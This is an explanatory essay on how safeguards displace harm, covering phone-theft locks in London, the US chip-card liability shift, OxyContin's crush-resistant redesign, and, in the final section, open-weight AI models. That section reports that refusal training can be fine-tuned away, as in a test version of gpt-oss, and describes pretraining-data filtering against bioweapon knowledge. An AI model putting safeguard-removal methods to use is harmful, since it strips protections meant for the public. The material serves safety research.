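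In October 2025 Onwurah told the Home Secretary in a letter that it was possible to design out phone theft, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. Apple had told the committee in writing that it was "now considering how IMEI-blocking could be enacted", though it had concerns about privacy and security. Google considered its existing protections robust. A government summit planned for May 2025 had not taken place.

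### On by default

The MPs also asked why phone owners must turn on some of their protections when drivers don't have to turn on an immobiliser. The witnesses gave good reasons. Google has a feature that locks a phone when it goes offline suspiciously, for example because a thief has wrapped it in foil. Wingrove pointed out that this could be a nuisance in the countryside, where phones often lose signal. Davis said that after his wife dropped her iPhone and broke the face camera, Stolen Device Protection kept it locked until she went home, where the passcode worked again.

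Defaults still make a large difference. By June 2025, about 91 percent of British iPhone users had the activation lock on, which turns on automatically with Find My. Only 55 percent had turned on Stolen Device Protection, even though Apple had prompted everyone to. Stolen Device Protection is newer and requires more of its users, so the default does not explain the whole gap.

On March 10, 2026, Metropolitan Police commissioner Sir Mark Rowley said he would ask the government to legislate if the industry did not make stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world by June (Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*). The Met wanted phones that were harder to reset, parts that would not work in another phone, worldwide blocking of stolen phones, and protections turned on by default. It later gave Apple, Google and Samsung until June 5 to report on their progress, according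 to The National's *Tech giants given police deadline on plan to make stolen phones impossible* (2026).

Apple released iOS 26.4, which turned on Stolen Device Protection by default, on March 24 (*About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4*, 2026), two weeks after the ultimatum. More than two years of pressure from police and politicians may well have caused the change, but the ultimatum did not, because MacRumors had already reported the new default in a test version in mid-February.

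9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* reports that the finished version of iOS 26.4 turned the feature on for ordinary users, and that phones managed by employers followed in the next update. The blog post *iOS 26.4* (2026) describes a screenshot of the test version with a large "Turn On" button above a small "Not Now", which is closer to a strong nudge than a default. The feature also needs a passcode, a face or fingerprint scan, location services and Find My, so it doesn't protect owners who have switched any of these off.

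Some owners disliked the change. The blogger planned to opt out after an earlier lockout and thought the feature was more likely to hurt than help. MacRumors readers complained about the hour's delay when trading in a phone or getting it repaired. The same update fixed a flaw that had let someone with the passcode open apps that were supposed to require a face check.

In June the Met announced that Apple had agreed to share data on stolen phones and had made a global change to its security (*Metropolitan Police's Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*). Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves* links the agreement to the new default. The Met and Apple now exchange stolen phones' identifiers to see whether the phones come back into use. This helps track phones, but the announcement does not mention the cloud block that the police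 had been asking for since 2023.

### Why thefts fell

The June announcement also reported that phone thefts and robberies had fallen 18 percent, or by about 14,000, in the year to May 2026. Apple's new default can explain very little of this drop because it arrived only about two months before that year ended. Thefts had been falling for much longer. Conway told MPs in June 2025 that they were down about 15 percent in the first months of that financial year, and they fell about 12 percent over 2025 as a whole.

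| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67,146 | |
| 2024 | 81,374 | +21% |
| 2025 | 71,499 | −12% |
| January to May 2026 | about 25,800 | −21% |
| June to August 2026 | about 14,000 | −16% |

The annual totals are sums of Bennett's figures, which for 2023 are slightly higher than the number Scates gave MPs. The January to May row is calculated from the percentages in the June announcement. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), published on October 8, gives 39,793 offences for January to August 2026 and 49,136 for the same months of 2025. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

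The fall was slightly slower from June to August, when the new default was in place throughout, than from January to May, when it was in place for only about the last two months. If the default were driving the fall, it should have sped up. This comparison is not decisive, since people take weeks to install updates and buyers abroad may take longer to notice that fewer phones work, but it doesn't support the idea that the default was responsible.

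The location of the fall in thefts suggests that the police were responsible, rather than Apple's change. Thefts in Westminster, the centre of London's tourist trade, fell by 4,500, or 46 percent, between January and May. London as a whole had 6,700 fewer, so Westminster accounts for two-thirds of the fall, and thefts in the rest of the city fell by only about 10 percent. Apple's change reached iPhones in every borough, but the extra police did not cover every borough. The mayor says he funded a doubling of officers in the West End. The fall elsewhere also suggests that thieves did not move to other boroughs.

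The police also pursued the exporters. In April 2026 three men pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods after an investigation into a network that may have sent up to 40,000 phones to China, about 40 percent of all those stolen in London at the time. Losing a buyer of that size could reduce thefts for a while even if every phone remained easy to reactivate. The police tend to credit enforcement. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that they attribute the fall in thefts to a dedicated task force with aerial surveillance.

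The best sign that the locks matter is that thieves have changed their methods. The Met reported in October that criminals were increasingly posing as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threatening them. They would have no reason to do this if they could unlock the phones without help. This is also a form of displacement, since victims are now targeted again after the theft. The Met says a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated, but gives no figure to compare with the earlier 84 percent.

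The share of stolen phones that are iPhones would be more informative than the Met's published totals, which combine all makes. That share was about 80 percent in 2024. If Apple's change is putting thieves off, it should fall, as the share of stolen cars with steering locks did in Britain.

The "four-year low" in the October headline refers to August, when police recorded 3,963 offences, the fewest for that month since 2022. That was still about 20 percent more than the 3,311 recorded in August 2022.

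### Legislation

Britain still does not require makers to disable stolen phones. The minister Lord Hanson was asked in March 2026 whether the government would legislate, and he replied that it wanted further action to break the business model behind the thefts (Home Office's *Mobile Phones* (2026)). In June Rowley wrote to the Home Secretary asking for a law that would make all phone companies publish data on stolen devices and how many reconnect. He also asked officials to start preparing minimum technical standards, in case the industry failed to deliver. In a poll of 1,109 adults for the Met, 83 percent supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones.

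In October the Met was still urging the government to consider legislation to make companies keep their commitments. The new powers ministers described that month are for the police, who will be able to search a property without a warrant when a stolen phone's signal leads them there.

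## Chip cards and the rule that moved fraud losses

When criminals copy a payment card, either the bank that issued it or the shop that accepted it usually loses the money. In October 2015 the American card industry changed the rule on which of the two had to pay, in order to spread a safer design.

### Copying a stripe and copying a chip

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the account number, the expiry date and a verification code that the bank wrote when it made the card. A shop's terminal sends these to the bank, which checks that they match. The code is the same for every purchase, so anyone who records the stripe has everything the bank will check. According to Sullivan (2013), in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, a counterfeiter needs only a computer, a device that reads and writes stripes, and an old card to write on. Criminals get the data by "skimming" (hiding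 a reader in a cash machine or petrol pump) or by hacking into companies that store it. In 2009 hackers exposed 130 million cards at one American payment processor.

The chip in a payment card is a tiny computer that holds a secret key. For each purchase, it combines the card's details with something unique to that purchase, such as a serial number, and encrypts the result to make a new code. The bank works out what the code should be and refuses any code that does not match or has been used before. A thief who records one purchase therefore cannot reuse its code, and cannot make a new one without the key.

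The first French chip cards, from 1992, used a fixed code, and criminals learned to reprogram them so that some purchases went through with any PIN. Between 2005 and 2008, French banks replaced them with cards that make a new code for each purchase, and counterfeiting fell substantially.

Even a good chip protects only the purchases that use it. Banks kept the stripe on the new cards so the cards would work in older terminals, but criminals could still copy the stripe and use the copy wherever shops swiped cards. The printed card number also still worked online.

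### Why the stripe lasted

All French banks were issuing chip cards by 1994, according to King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019). EMV is the international chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. Britain began its national rollout in October 2003 and aimed to finish by February 2006. American banks and shops mostly waited until 2015.

A chip card is no safer than a striped one until shops have terminals that read it, whereas an immobiliser protects a car even if no other car has one. A bank that issued chip cards early would have paid for them and still lost money to counterfeiters. Because banks generally bore the cost of in-person fraud, a shop that bought a terminal early would have been paying to reduce the banks' losses. Finextra, a financial news site, summarises a Federal Reserve analysis that attributed slow American progress to conflicts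 of interest, inadequate incentives and a lack of co-ordination.

Fraud losses were also small relative to the cost of replacing every card and terminal. Sullivan estimates that U.S. card fraud came to about $3.4 billion in 2009, or 11 cents for every $100 spent.

### The liability shift, step by step

In many other countries, governments pushed the industry to adopt chips. In the United States, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard did so through their own rules. The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that liability for in-person fraud would shift on October 1, 2015. Cooper and Zywicki emphasise in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that no government mandate was involved.

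Suppose a criminal copies the stripe of somebody's card onto a blank one and uses it to buy a $500 television. The cardholder reports the purchase and the bank refunds it. Before the rule took effect, the bank bore the $500 loss whatever equipment the shop had. Afterward, who bore the loss depended on which of them had adopted the chip.

| Did the bank put a chip in the real card? | Did the shop have a chip terminal? | Who loses the $500 after October 1, 2015? |
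|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bank |
| No | Yes | Bank |
| Yes | No | Shop |
| Yes | Yes | Bank |

The rule changed only one of the four outcomes, but that gave banks and shops a reason to act. A bank that issued chip cards could pass counterfeit losses to shops without chip terminals, and a shop could avoid those losses by buying a terminal. Banks recover the money through a "chargeback", which reverses the payment after the shop has handed over the television.

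The situation in the last row can arise even though the terminal should ask for the chip. Criminals sometimes damage the chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal falls back on the stripe. Banks are generally liable for those purchases.

Chips spread quickly after the rule took effect. Their share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2 percent in 2015 to 26.4 percent in 2016, according to *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). By 2022 it was nearly 90 percent for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. The rule did not apply to petrol stations until October 2020.

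### What happened to counterfeiting

Counterfeit fraud on British cards rose at first but eventually almost disappeared. The figures below come from Sullivan for 2005 and 2008, and for later years from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Losses on British cards | 2005 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £97m | £170m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
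| Remote purchases (online, phone or mail) | £183m | £328m | £432.3m | £423.5m |

Criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies abroad, where many shops and cash machines did not yet read chips. This fraud fell as other countries adopted chips, much as thefts of old cars fell once more of them had immobilisers. The remaining £4.7 million in losses comes mainly from copies used in countries without full chip coverage.

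Fraud also rose where part of the system was slow to switch to chips. The Netherlands switched later than most of its neighbours, and its losses to skimming grew from €2.5 million in 2005 to nearly €40 million in 2011. Almost half of the successful attacks on payment terminals in 2011 were in unattended car parks. In Australia, counterfeiting rose after the liability shifts of 2013 and 2014 because cash machines had until the end of 2016 to start reading chips, then fell sharply in 2017.

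In the United States, counterfeit fraud fell 14 percent between 2015 and 2016, from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. Later data, which cover only debit cards, are disappointing. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, where a debit payment usually needs no PIN, counterfeit fraud accounted for $9.00 of every $10,000 spent in person in 2015, $6.60 in 2017 and $9.10 in 2021. It was still $8.00 in 2023, according to the Kansas City Fed's February 2026 update. On networks that traditionally require a PIN, such as STAR, the rate fell from $3.20 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021, then rose to $2.20. The rate in France and Australia was about 10 cents in 2021.

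These American rates depend on an assumption about how the largest banks' payments divide between in-person and remote, so small changes may not be real. The gap with France and Australia is far too large for that assumption to explain. Chips were already used for nearly nine in ten in-person purchases, so the magnetic stripe seems to allow a great deal of fraud in the rest. The Kansas City Fed suspects that a rise in skimming explains part of that fraud.

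Stolen American cards are also easier to use. Many countries require a PIN with the chip, but Visa, Mastercard and Discover asked only for a signature and then dropped that requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on their networks tripled from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.80 in 2023.

### Displacement or growth in online shopping?

Chips cannot protect a purchase in which the shop never sees the card, so most observers expected fraud to move online. Fortune (2015) warned of this on the day of the American shift, citing European figures. But online shopping was also growing quickly, and more spending would have brought more fraud even if no criminal had changed methods. King attributes the increase in Britain to both causes but does not say how much each contributed.

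In the United States, remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, an increase of $1.17 billion. The fraud rate rose from $15.50 to $18.70 per $10,000 of remote spending, which implies that remote spending grew by about 11 percent. At the 2015 rate, that extra spending would have added about $0.39 billion of fraud. The other $0.78 billion, roughly two-thirds of the increase, came from the higher rate. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion over the same period.

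That match is probably partly a coincidence, even though it looks as if almost every lost dollar was displaced. Gerdes and colleagues warn against reading much into two years of data, and remote fraud rates were rising before the chips arrived. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found no surge in remote fraud on debit cards. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the remote fraud rate rose by $2.60 per $10,000 in the two years before the shift and by less than $2 in the two years after. Hayashi suggests that criminals had little reason to move while stripes still worked, and that American shops and banks already had good tools against online fraud. Both findings may be right, because Hayashi's data exclude credit cards, which accounted for more than two-thirds of American card fraud in 2016.

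Over a longer period, growth in spending clearly matters more. Remote debit spending on the same networks rose fivefold, from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, while the fraud rate rose by a little under half between 2013 and 2019. Displacement therefore seems to account for at most two-thirds of the initial jump in American remote fraud and a much smaller part of the increase since.

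In Britain, some of the displacement was temporary. Remote fraud fell after 2008 as more online shops adopted 3D Secure, an extra check that is now often a one-time passcode. Losses rose again to a peak of £506.4 million in 2018, but by 2025 they were slightly below their 2016 level. Total card fraud fell over the decade from about 8.4p to 5.7p in every £100 spent.

However, the number of remote purchase fraud cases counted by British banks rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Criminals now trick people into giving away their passcodes.

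### What the shift cost shops

Shops now bear more of the losses from American debit card fraud than banks do. The table multiplies each group's share of losses by the overall fraud rates, both from the Federal Reserve's December 2025 report, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

| Losses per $10,000 of debit spending | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Banks | $4.70 | $5.00 |
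| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Total fraud losses more than doubled, while banks' losses barely changed. The liability shift is only part of the reason, because American shops were already generally liable for remote fraud, and remote purchases grew to almost half of debit spending. But shops' share of in-person losses also increased. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks in 2021, shops lost $7.90 per $10,000 to in-person debit fraud and banks lost $4.30.

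A new chip terminal was not clearly worth the cost for a small shop. Counterfeit fraud took about $10 of every $10,000 spent in person in 2015, so a shop with an average fraud rate and $300,000 a year in card sales could expect to lose about $300 a year without one. A $600 terminal would have paid for itself in two years. A café with a tenth of those sales would have needed 20 years, while a small electronics shop, whose goods are easy to resell, might have needed a few months. About a third of American storefronts still did not accept chips in 2018, which may have been a sensible choice for many of them.

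In *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, the Merchants Payments Coalition complains that shops pay for fraud twice, because their fees on each debit purchase already cover expected fraud. The coalition lobbies for merchants, but its figures on who bears the losses match the Federal Reserve's.

The increase in cardholders' losses is harder to explain. American rules limit a debit cardholder's loss to $50 if they report a missing card within two business days and $500 if they take longer. If they miss a deadline 60 days after their statement, there is no limit on later losses. These rules did not change between 2011 and 2021. The Kansas City Fed suggests that cardholders may have become more careless, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but does not know which.

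### Ross Anderson's argument about incentives

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that security is often poor because the people who run a system do not bear the losses when it fails. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), he compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. An American bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. He wrote that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. Proposals to make AI developers liable for the harm their models cause rest on similar reasoning.

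The spread of chip terminals after October 2015 supports Anderson's argument, as does the limited use of PINs in the United States. In 2015, in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN had less than a third of the fraud rate of payments without one. The card networks decide whether to require a PIN but do not share the fraud losses. In a lawsuit against Visa, Walmart claimed that Visa earned more from signature payments than from PIN payments, according to ACFE Insights' *Fraud Displaced During EMV Transition*.

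The history of the magnetic stripe fits the argument less well. American banks, which Anderson uses as his good example, bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards but kept the stripe longer than banks in almost any other rich country. By 2009, fraud made up a larger share of card spending in the United States than in Britain or France. The banks' liability did not help much because the remedy depended on millions of shops that did not bear the losses.

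Online shops in the United States usually pay for remote fraud. 3D Secure would move that liability to the bank, yet few American shops use it. They may fear losing customers who give up at the extra verification step. If so, making a business pay for fraud leads it to adopt only the security that is worth the cost to that business, and some fraud will remain.

In a larger test, Britain has required banks since October 2024 to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money from their own accounts, up to £85,000. Losses from this kind of fraud, including payments outside the new rule, rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Computer Weekly, citing the payments regulator, reports that banks reimbursed 88 percent of victims.

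The rise does not refute Anderson. UK Finance says many of the investment and romance scams reported in 2025 had begun earlier. Banks also control only part of how a scam unfolds, since about two-thirds of cases start online, often on platforms that the rule does not require to reimburse victims. Losses rose 35 percent for scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, whom they may trust more than the bank's warnings. Losses fell about 13 percent for scams that divert a payment meant for somebody else, which banks can often catch by checking the name on the account. But those scams had been declining for several years before banks had to reimburse victims, so the new rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

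## The crush-resistant painkiller that moved misuse to heroin

A dollar stolen online does the same damage as one stolen in a shop, but some drugs kill far more of their users than others. When the maker of OxyContin, an American prescription painkiller, redesigned the tablet in 2010, misuse of it fell, but some of the people who had misused it moved to heroin. According to the leading estimates, the redesign saved no lives overall in its first few years and later caused a great many deaths.

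Purdue Pharma had sold OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, since 1996. In August 2010 it introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, to stop people from getting 12 hours' worth of the drug at once.

OxyContin is closer to a tool than a target, since the person misusing it has the tablet and wants the safeguard to fail. But Purdue was the only legal maker, so it could change every new tablet. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) report in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that Purdue stopped shipping the old version on August 5, 2010 and began shipping only the new one on August 9, without public notice. Old tablets made up 7.4 percent of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 and 0.6 percent by that December. By comparison, immobilisers took about 20 years to reach almost 90 percent of Dutch cars.

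Patients who took the drug as prescribed lost nothing obvious. The new tablet delivered the same medicine, and the price did not change.

### Misuse of OxyContin fell

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that self-reported misuse of OxyContin in a national household survey fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required Purdue to run four studies and presented the results to its outside advisers in September 2020. The table combines accounts from the medical news site MDedge and the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (*Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval*, 2021).

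| Source of data | Result after the redesign | FDA reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people in or entering addiction treatment | The kinds of misuse that the tablet targets fell by up to 52% | Fairly compelling |
| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposure fell by up to 28% | Other trends may explain the fall |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | OxyContin misuse fell by up to 27% | Mixed |
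| Insurance claims of about 957,000 patients | No evidence of a change in overdoses | Unclear whether overdoses fell |

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced the misuse it targeted. Only two thought it had reduced misuse of the drug overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses.

Purdue argued that overdoses fell among patients prescribed OxyContin alone. FDA staff accepted this but said that few people used OxyContin without other opioids, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020).

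### Heroin deaths in states with more OxyContin misuse

Heroin deaths in the United States changed little between 1999 and 2010, then rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people by 2014. The whole country got the new tablet at once, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

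Their basic equation is

heroin deaths per 100,000 = δ × (state's OxyContin misuse rate before 2010) + state + year

with a separate δ for each year. The state term allows for lasting differences between states, and the year term for anything that affected them all, such as cheaper heroin. Before 2010, δ was close to zero, which means that states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than others and no faster growth in them. It rose from 2011 onwards.

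By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a 0.8-point fall in misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for every percentage point by which the new tablet cut misuse.

Once Alpert and colleagues accounted for OxyContin misuse, misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths, which makes a general crackdown on opioids a less likely cause of the rise. The result also held when they left out Florida, which was closing "pill mills" (clinics that handed out opioids freely) at about the same time.

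Alpert and colleagues estimate that the redesign caused as much as 80 percent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They put the actual rise at 101 percent and predict a rise of only 21 percent without the redesign. But that prediction is for a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, and even Illinois had some. They also describe the same rise as "three-fold", which does not match 101 percent. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than that the redesign caused most of the rise.

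### The month the trend changed

Evans and colleagues used monthly data to test when the heroin death rate changed. For each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the rate before that month and another to the rate after it, then picked the month at which the two curves differed most clearly. That month was September 2010, one month after the switch. When they applied the same method to oxycodone prescriptions, the break came in August 2010. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010, though they should have if doctors had simply become warier of opioids.

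They then sorted states by how much oxycodone each had received before the switch and how many heroin deaths each already had, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to get. In states high on both, growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not slow and may have sped up slightly. In the other three groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the switch. The improvement was clearest in states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, and the difference between those states and the states high on both was statistically significant.

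Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationally, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, but their test shows only that one-for-one replacement cannot be ruled out. Alpert and colleagues likewise found no effect on total overdose deaths, but their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate rise or fall. There is good evidence that the redesign increased heroin deaths up to 2013, but estimates of its net effect on overdose deaths are much less precise.

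### The longer run

The best argument for the new tablet was that its benefits would come slowly. People already misusing OxyContin might switch to something else, but fewer new people would start. Evans and colleagues still expected this benefit to be small, and roughly calculated that it would mean about 120 fewer deaths a year in the long run.

In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the harm had grown. They estimate that the redesign added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, a 14 percent increase, and 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, which more than doubled the rate. First-time admissions to treatment for heroin also rose faster in the states most exposed to the redesign, so there was no sign that fewer people were becoming dependent.

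Much of the later increase came from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. Deaths involving synthetic opioids began to rise in the more exposed states in 2013. Among cocaine deaths, only those that also involved synthetic opioids followed the same pattern. Powell and Pacula think the growing number of heroin buyers gave suppliers a reason to bring in fentanyl, which then got into other drugs.

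The 11.6 figure has the same weakness as the 80 percent, since it also compares the country with one that had no OxyContin misuse. The 2017 estimate is 20.4 extra deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of earlier misuse, so the 11.6 figure implies a national misuse rate of about 0.57 percent. Using Illinois's rate of 0.26 percent, the lowest of any state, as the baseline instead of zero gives about 6 extra deaths per 100,000, which is still a very large effect.

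Other differences between these states and the rest also become harder to rule out over seven years. Fentanyl might have reached some of them first because of who supplied their heroin. But neighbouring states often had very different rates of OxyContin misuse, which makes a purely regional explanation less likely. The results also changed little when Powell and Pacula adjusted for each state's age and ethnic make-up.

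### Disagreement about the cause

Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review, which Alpert and colleagues discuss, that the redesign and other opioid policies were not the main drivers of the heroin epidemic because heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that heroin deaths had risen slowly since 2007, but point out that this earlier rise doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010.

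Florida's pill mills are a more serious rival explanation. In 2009 a quarter of all American oxycodone shipments went to Florida, and people drove there from as far away as Ohio to get the drug. Closing the clinics could also have pushed their customers towards heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2014 heroin deaths had risen 4.5-fold in the states that had relied on Florida and 3.5-fold in the rest, and they conclude that the closures explain at most a quarter of the rise in the first group. The most important measures against the clinics also took effect in the second half of 2011, about a year after heroin deaths began to rise.

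The FDA's advisers were more cautious than the economists. Some noted that the new tablet had coincided with a move to heroin, but thought it was hard to prove that the tablet had caused it. FDA reviewers wrote that it was "unclear" whether the redesign had "a net public health benefit". Their conclusion is much milder than Powell and Pacula's, but it does not support the idea that the redesign saved lives.

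### Why displacement did more harm than with cars

A thief who moves from a new car to an older one commits one theft instead of another, so even complete displacement would only have cancelled the immobiliser's benefit. When OxyContin became crush-resistant, even partial displacement to heroin made things worse, for reasons that can be checked in advance for other products.

Joyriders often gave up when cars became hard to start, but many of the people stopped by the crush-resistant tablet were dependent on opioids and would go to much more trouble to replace them. Cicero and Ellis asked 153 OxyContin users in treatment how they had responded to the new tablet. A third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and only 3 percent said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. Of those who switched, 70 percent had moved to heroin. These users had serious addictions, and most people who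 misuse painkillers never try heroin. But so many people misused painkillers that the small share who moved to heroin was enough to increase heroin deaths sharply.

Heroin, a close substitute, was also already on sale. A pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 but under $500 by 2012, after adjusting for inflation, and sellers had spread from the cities into suburbs and rural areas. The best evidence that heroin's availability mattered is Evans and colleagues' comparison of states, which found that combined deaths slowed where heroin was scarce.

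Heroin was also more dangerous than the painkillers it replaced. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of people who use heroin. At those rates, deaths rise if more than 30 of every 100 people who stop misusing painkillers move to heroin. The true threshold was probably higher, because people who misused OxyContin in the way the new tablet prevents were at greater risk than the average recreational user. Still, a safeguard that stops most of the people it affects can do harm overall if the rest move to something several times as deadly.

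Powell and Pacula's results also point to a slower danger, which is that new customers can change the market they move into. People who had never used OxyContin died from cocaine that contained fentanyl.

The timing probably made all of this worse, because Purdue changed the tablet 14 years after launch, when many people were already dependent. If the tablet had been crush-resistant in 1996, there would have been far fewer dependent people who might switch to heroin. Alpert and colleagues suggest that a similar change might work better in countries where opioid problems are only beginning.

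The same conditions can apply to AI models. When a hosted model refuses a request, the person may be determined to continue and able to switch to an open-weight model. The refusal can then do harm if the second model gives more dangerous help, or if switching takes the person out of sight of a provider who could have noticed and intervened.

### Who gained and who lost

Purdue had a commercial reason to want the new tablet. OxyContin brought in more than $3 billion in 2010, and a patent on the original version was due to expire on April 16, 2013. On that day the FDA (2013) refused to approve generic copies of the original, which Purdue had sold for 14 years, ruling that the company had withdrawn it "for reasons of safety or effectiveness". Purdue had pushed for this decision, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

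The FDA refused a similar request from Endo, which had replaced the original version of its opioid Opana ER and wanted the agency to block generic copies of it. RAPS points out that the original already had generic competitors, so granting the request would have meant taking products off the market, although the FDA did not give this as a reason.

In January 2014 a federal court limited Purdue's advantage by ruling that the patent claims at issue on the new tablet were invalid, though it found that the generic maker Teva had infringed them (Robins Kaplan's *Purdue Pharma L.P. v. Teva Pharms. USA, Inc* (2014)).

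The FDA also let Purdue describe its abuse-deterrence studies on the label from April 2013. A company document, *Exhibit 91*, records that Purdue emailed prescribers to publicise both decisions. *Worst Pills, Best Pills* reports that nearly half of 320 prescribers surveyed for the FDA wrongly believed either that drugs with such labels were less addictive or that they had been proven to reduce misuse by mouth. One FDA adviser worried that the tablets gave doctors "a false sense of security".

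The ruling on generics came seven years before the FDA's advisers reviewed the required studies. By then, according to Evans and colleagues, five states already had laws making insurers cover abuse-deterrent drugs, and 15 more were considering similar ones.

Heroin users suffered most of the early harm. The extra deaths were concentrated among white people of working age, and more of them were men than women. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of legal claims over how it had marketed OxyContin, not over the change to the tablet.

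## Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models before release

When Purdue changed its tablet, the old version almost disappeared from prescriptions within about 16 months. The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot expect the same, because old copies keep working and anyone can share them for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety group Concordia AI, describes open release as one-directional, since a company can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published.

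The developer also permanently loses the controls that the provider of a hosted model keeps, as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Websites that host model files can refuse to carry a dangerous version, which is the nearest thing to a recall, but private copies remain.

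Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a test version to stop refusing requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues.

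Most people could not strip the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, but a skilled team can do it and republish the model for anyone to download. By contrast, a thief who learns to beat a car immobiliser still has to beat the one in the next car.

Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that someone who removes the model's refusals can extract less of it.

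### Filtering the training text, step by step

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Filtering removes chosen material from the text before pretraining starts.

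The most detailed public account comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of UK AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI. They first had to choose what the model should not know, and picked biology close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons but harmless in itself, using a public test called WMDP-Bio and its 24,453 accompanying documents.

Next, a language model listed key terms from those documents, and a simple program searched the whole training collection for them, which took little computing power. About 92 percent of the collection's documents contained fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review.

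The remaining 8 percent could go to a more careful check. Words like "pathogen" often appear in harmless text, so the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to pick out the ones that were really about the unwanted topic. This check used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training the model. For most of the training text, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

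They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and the others on filtered versions of the same length.

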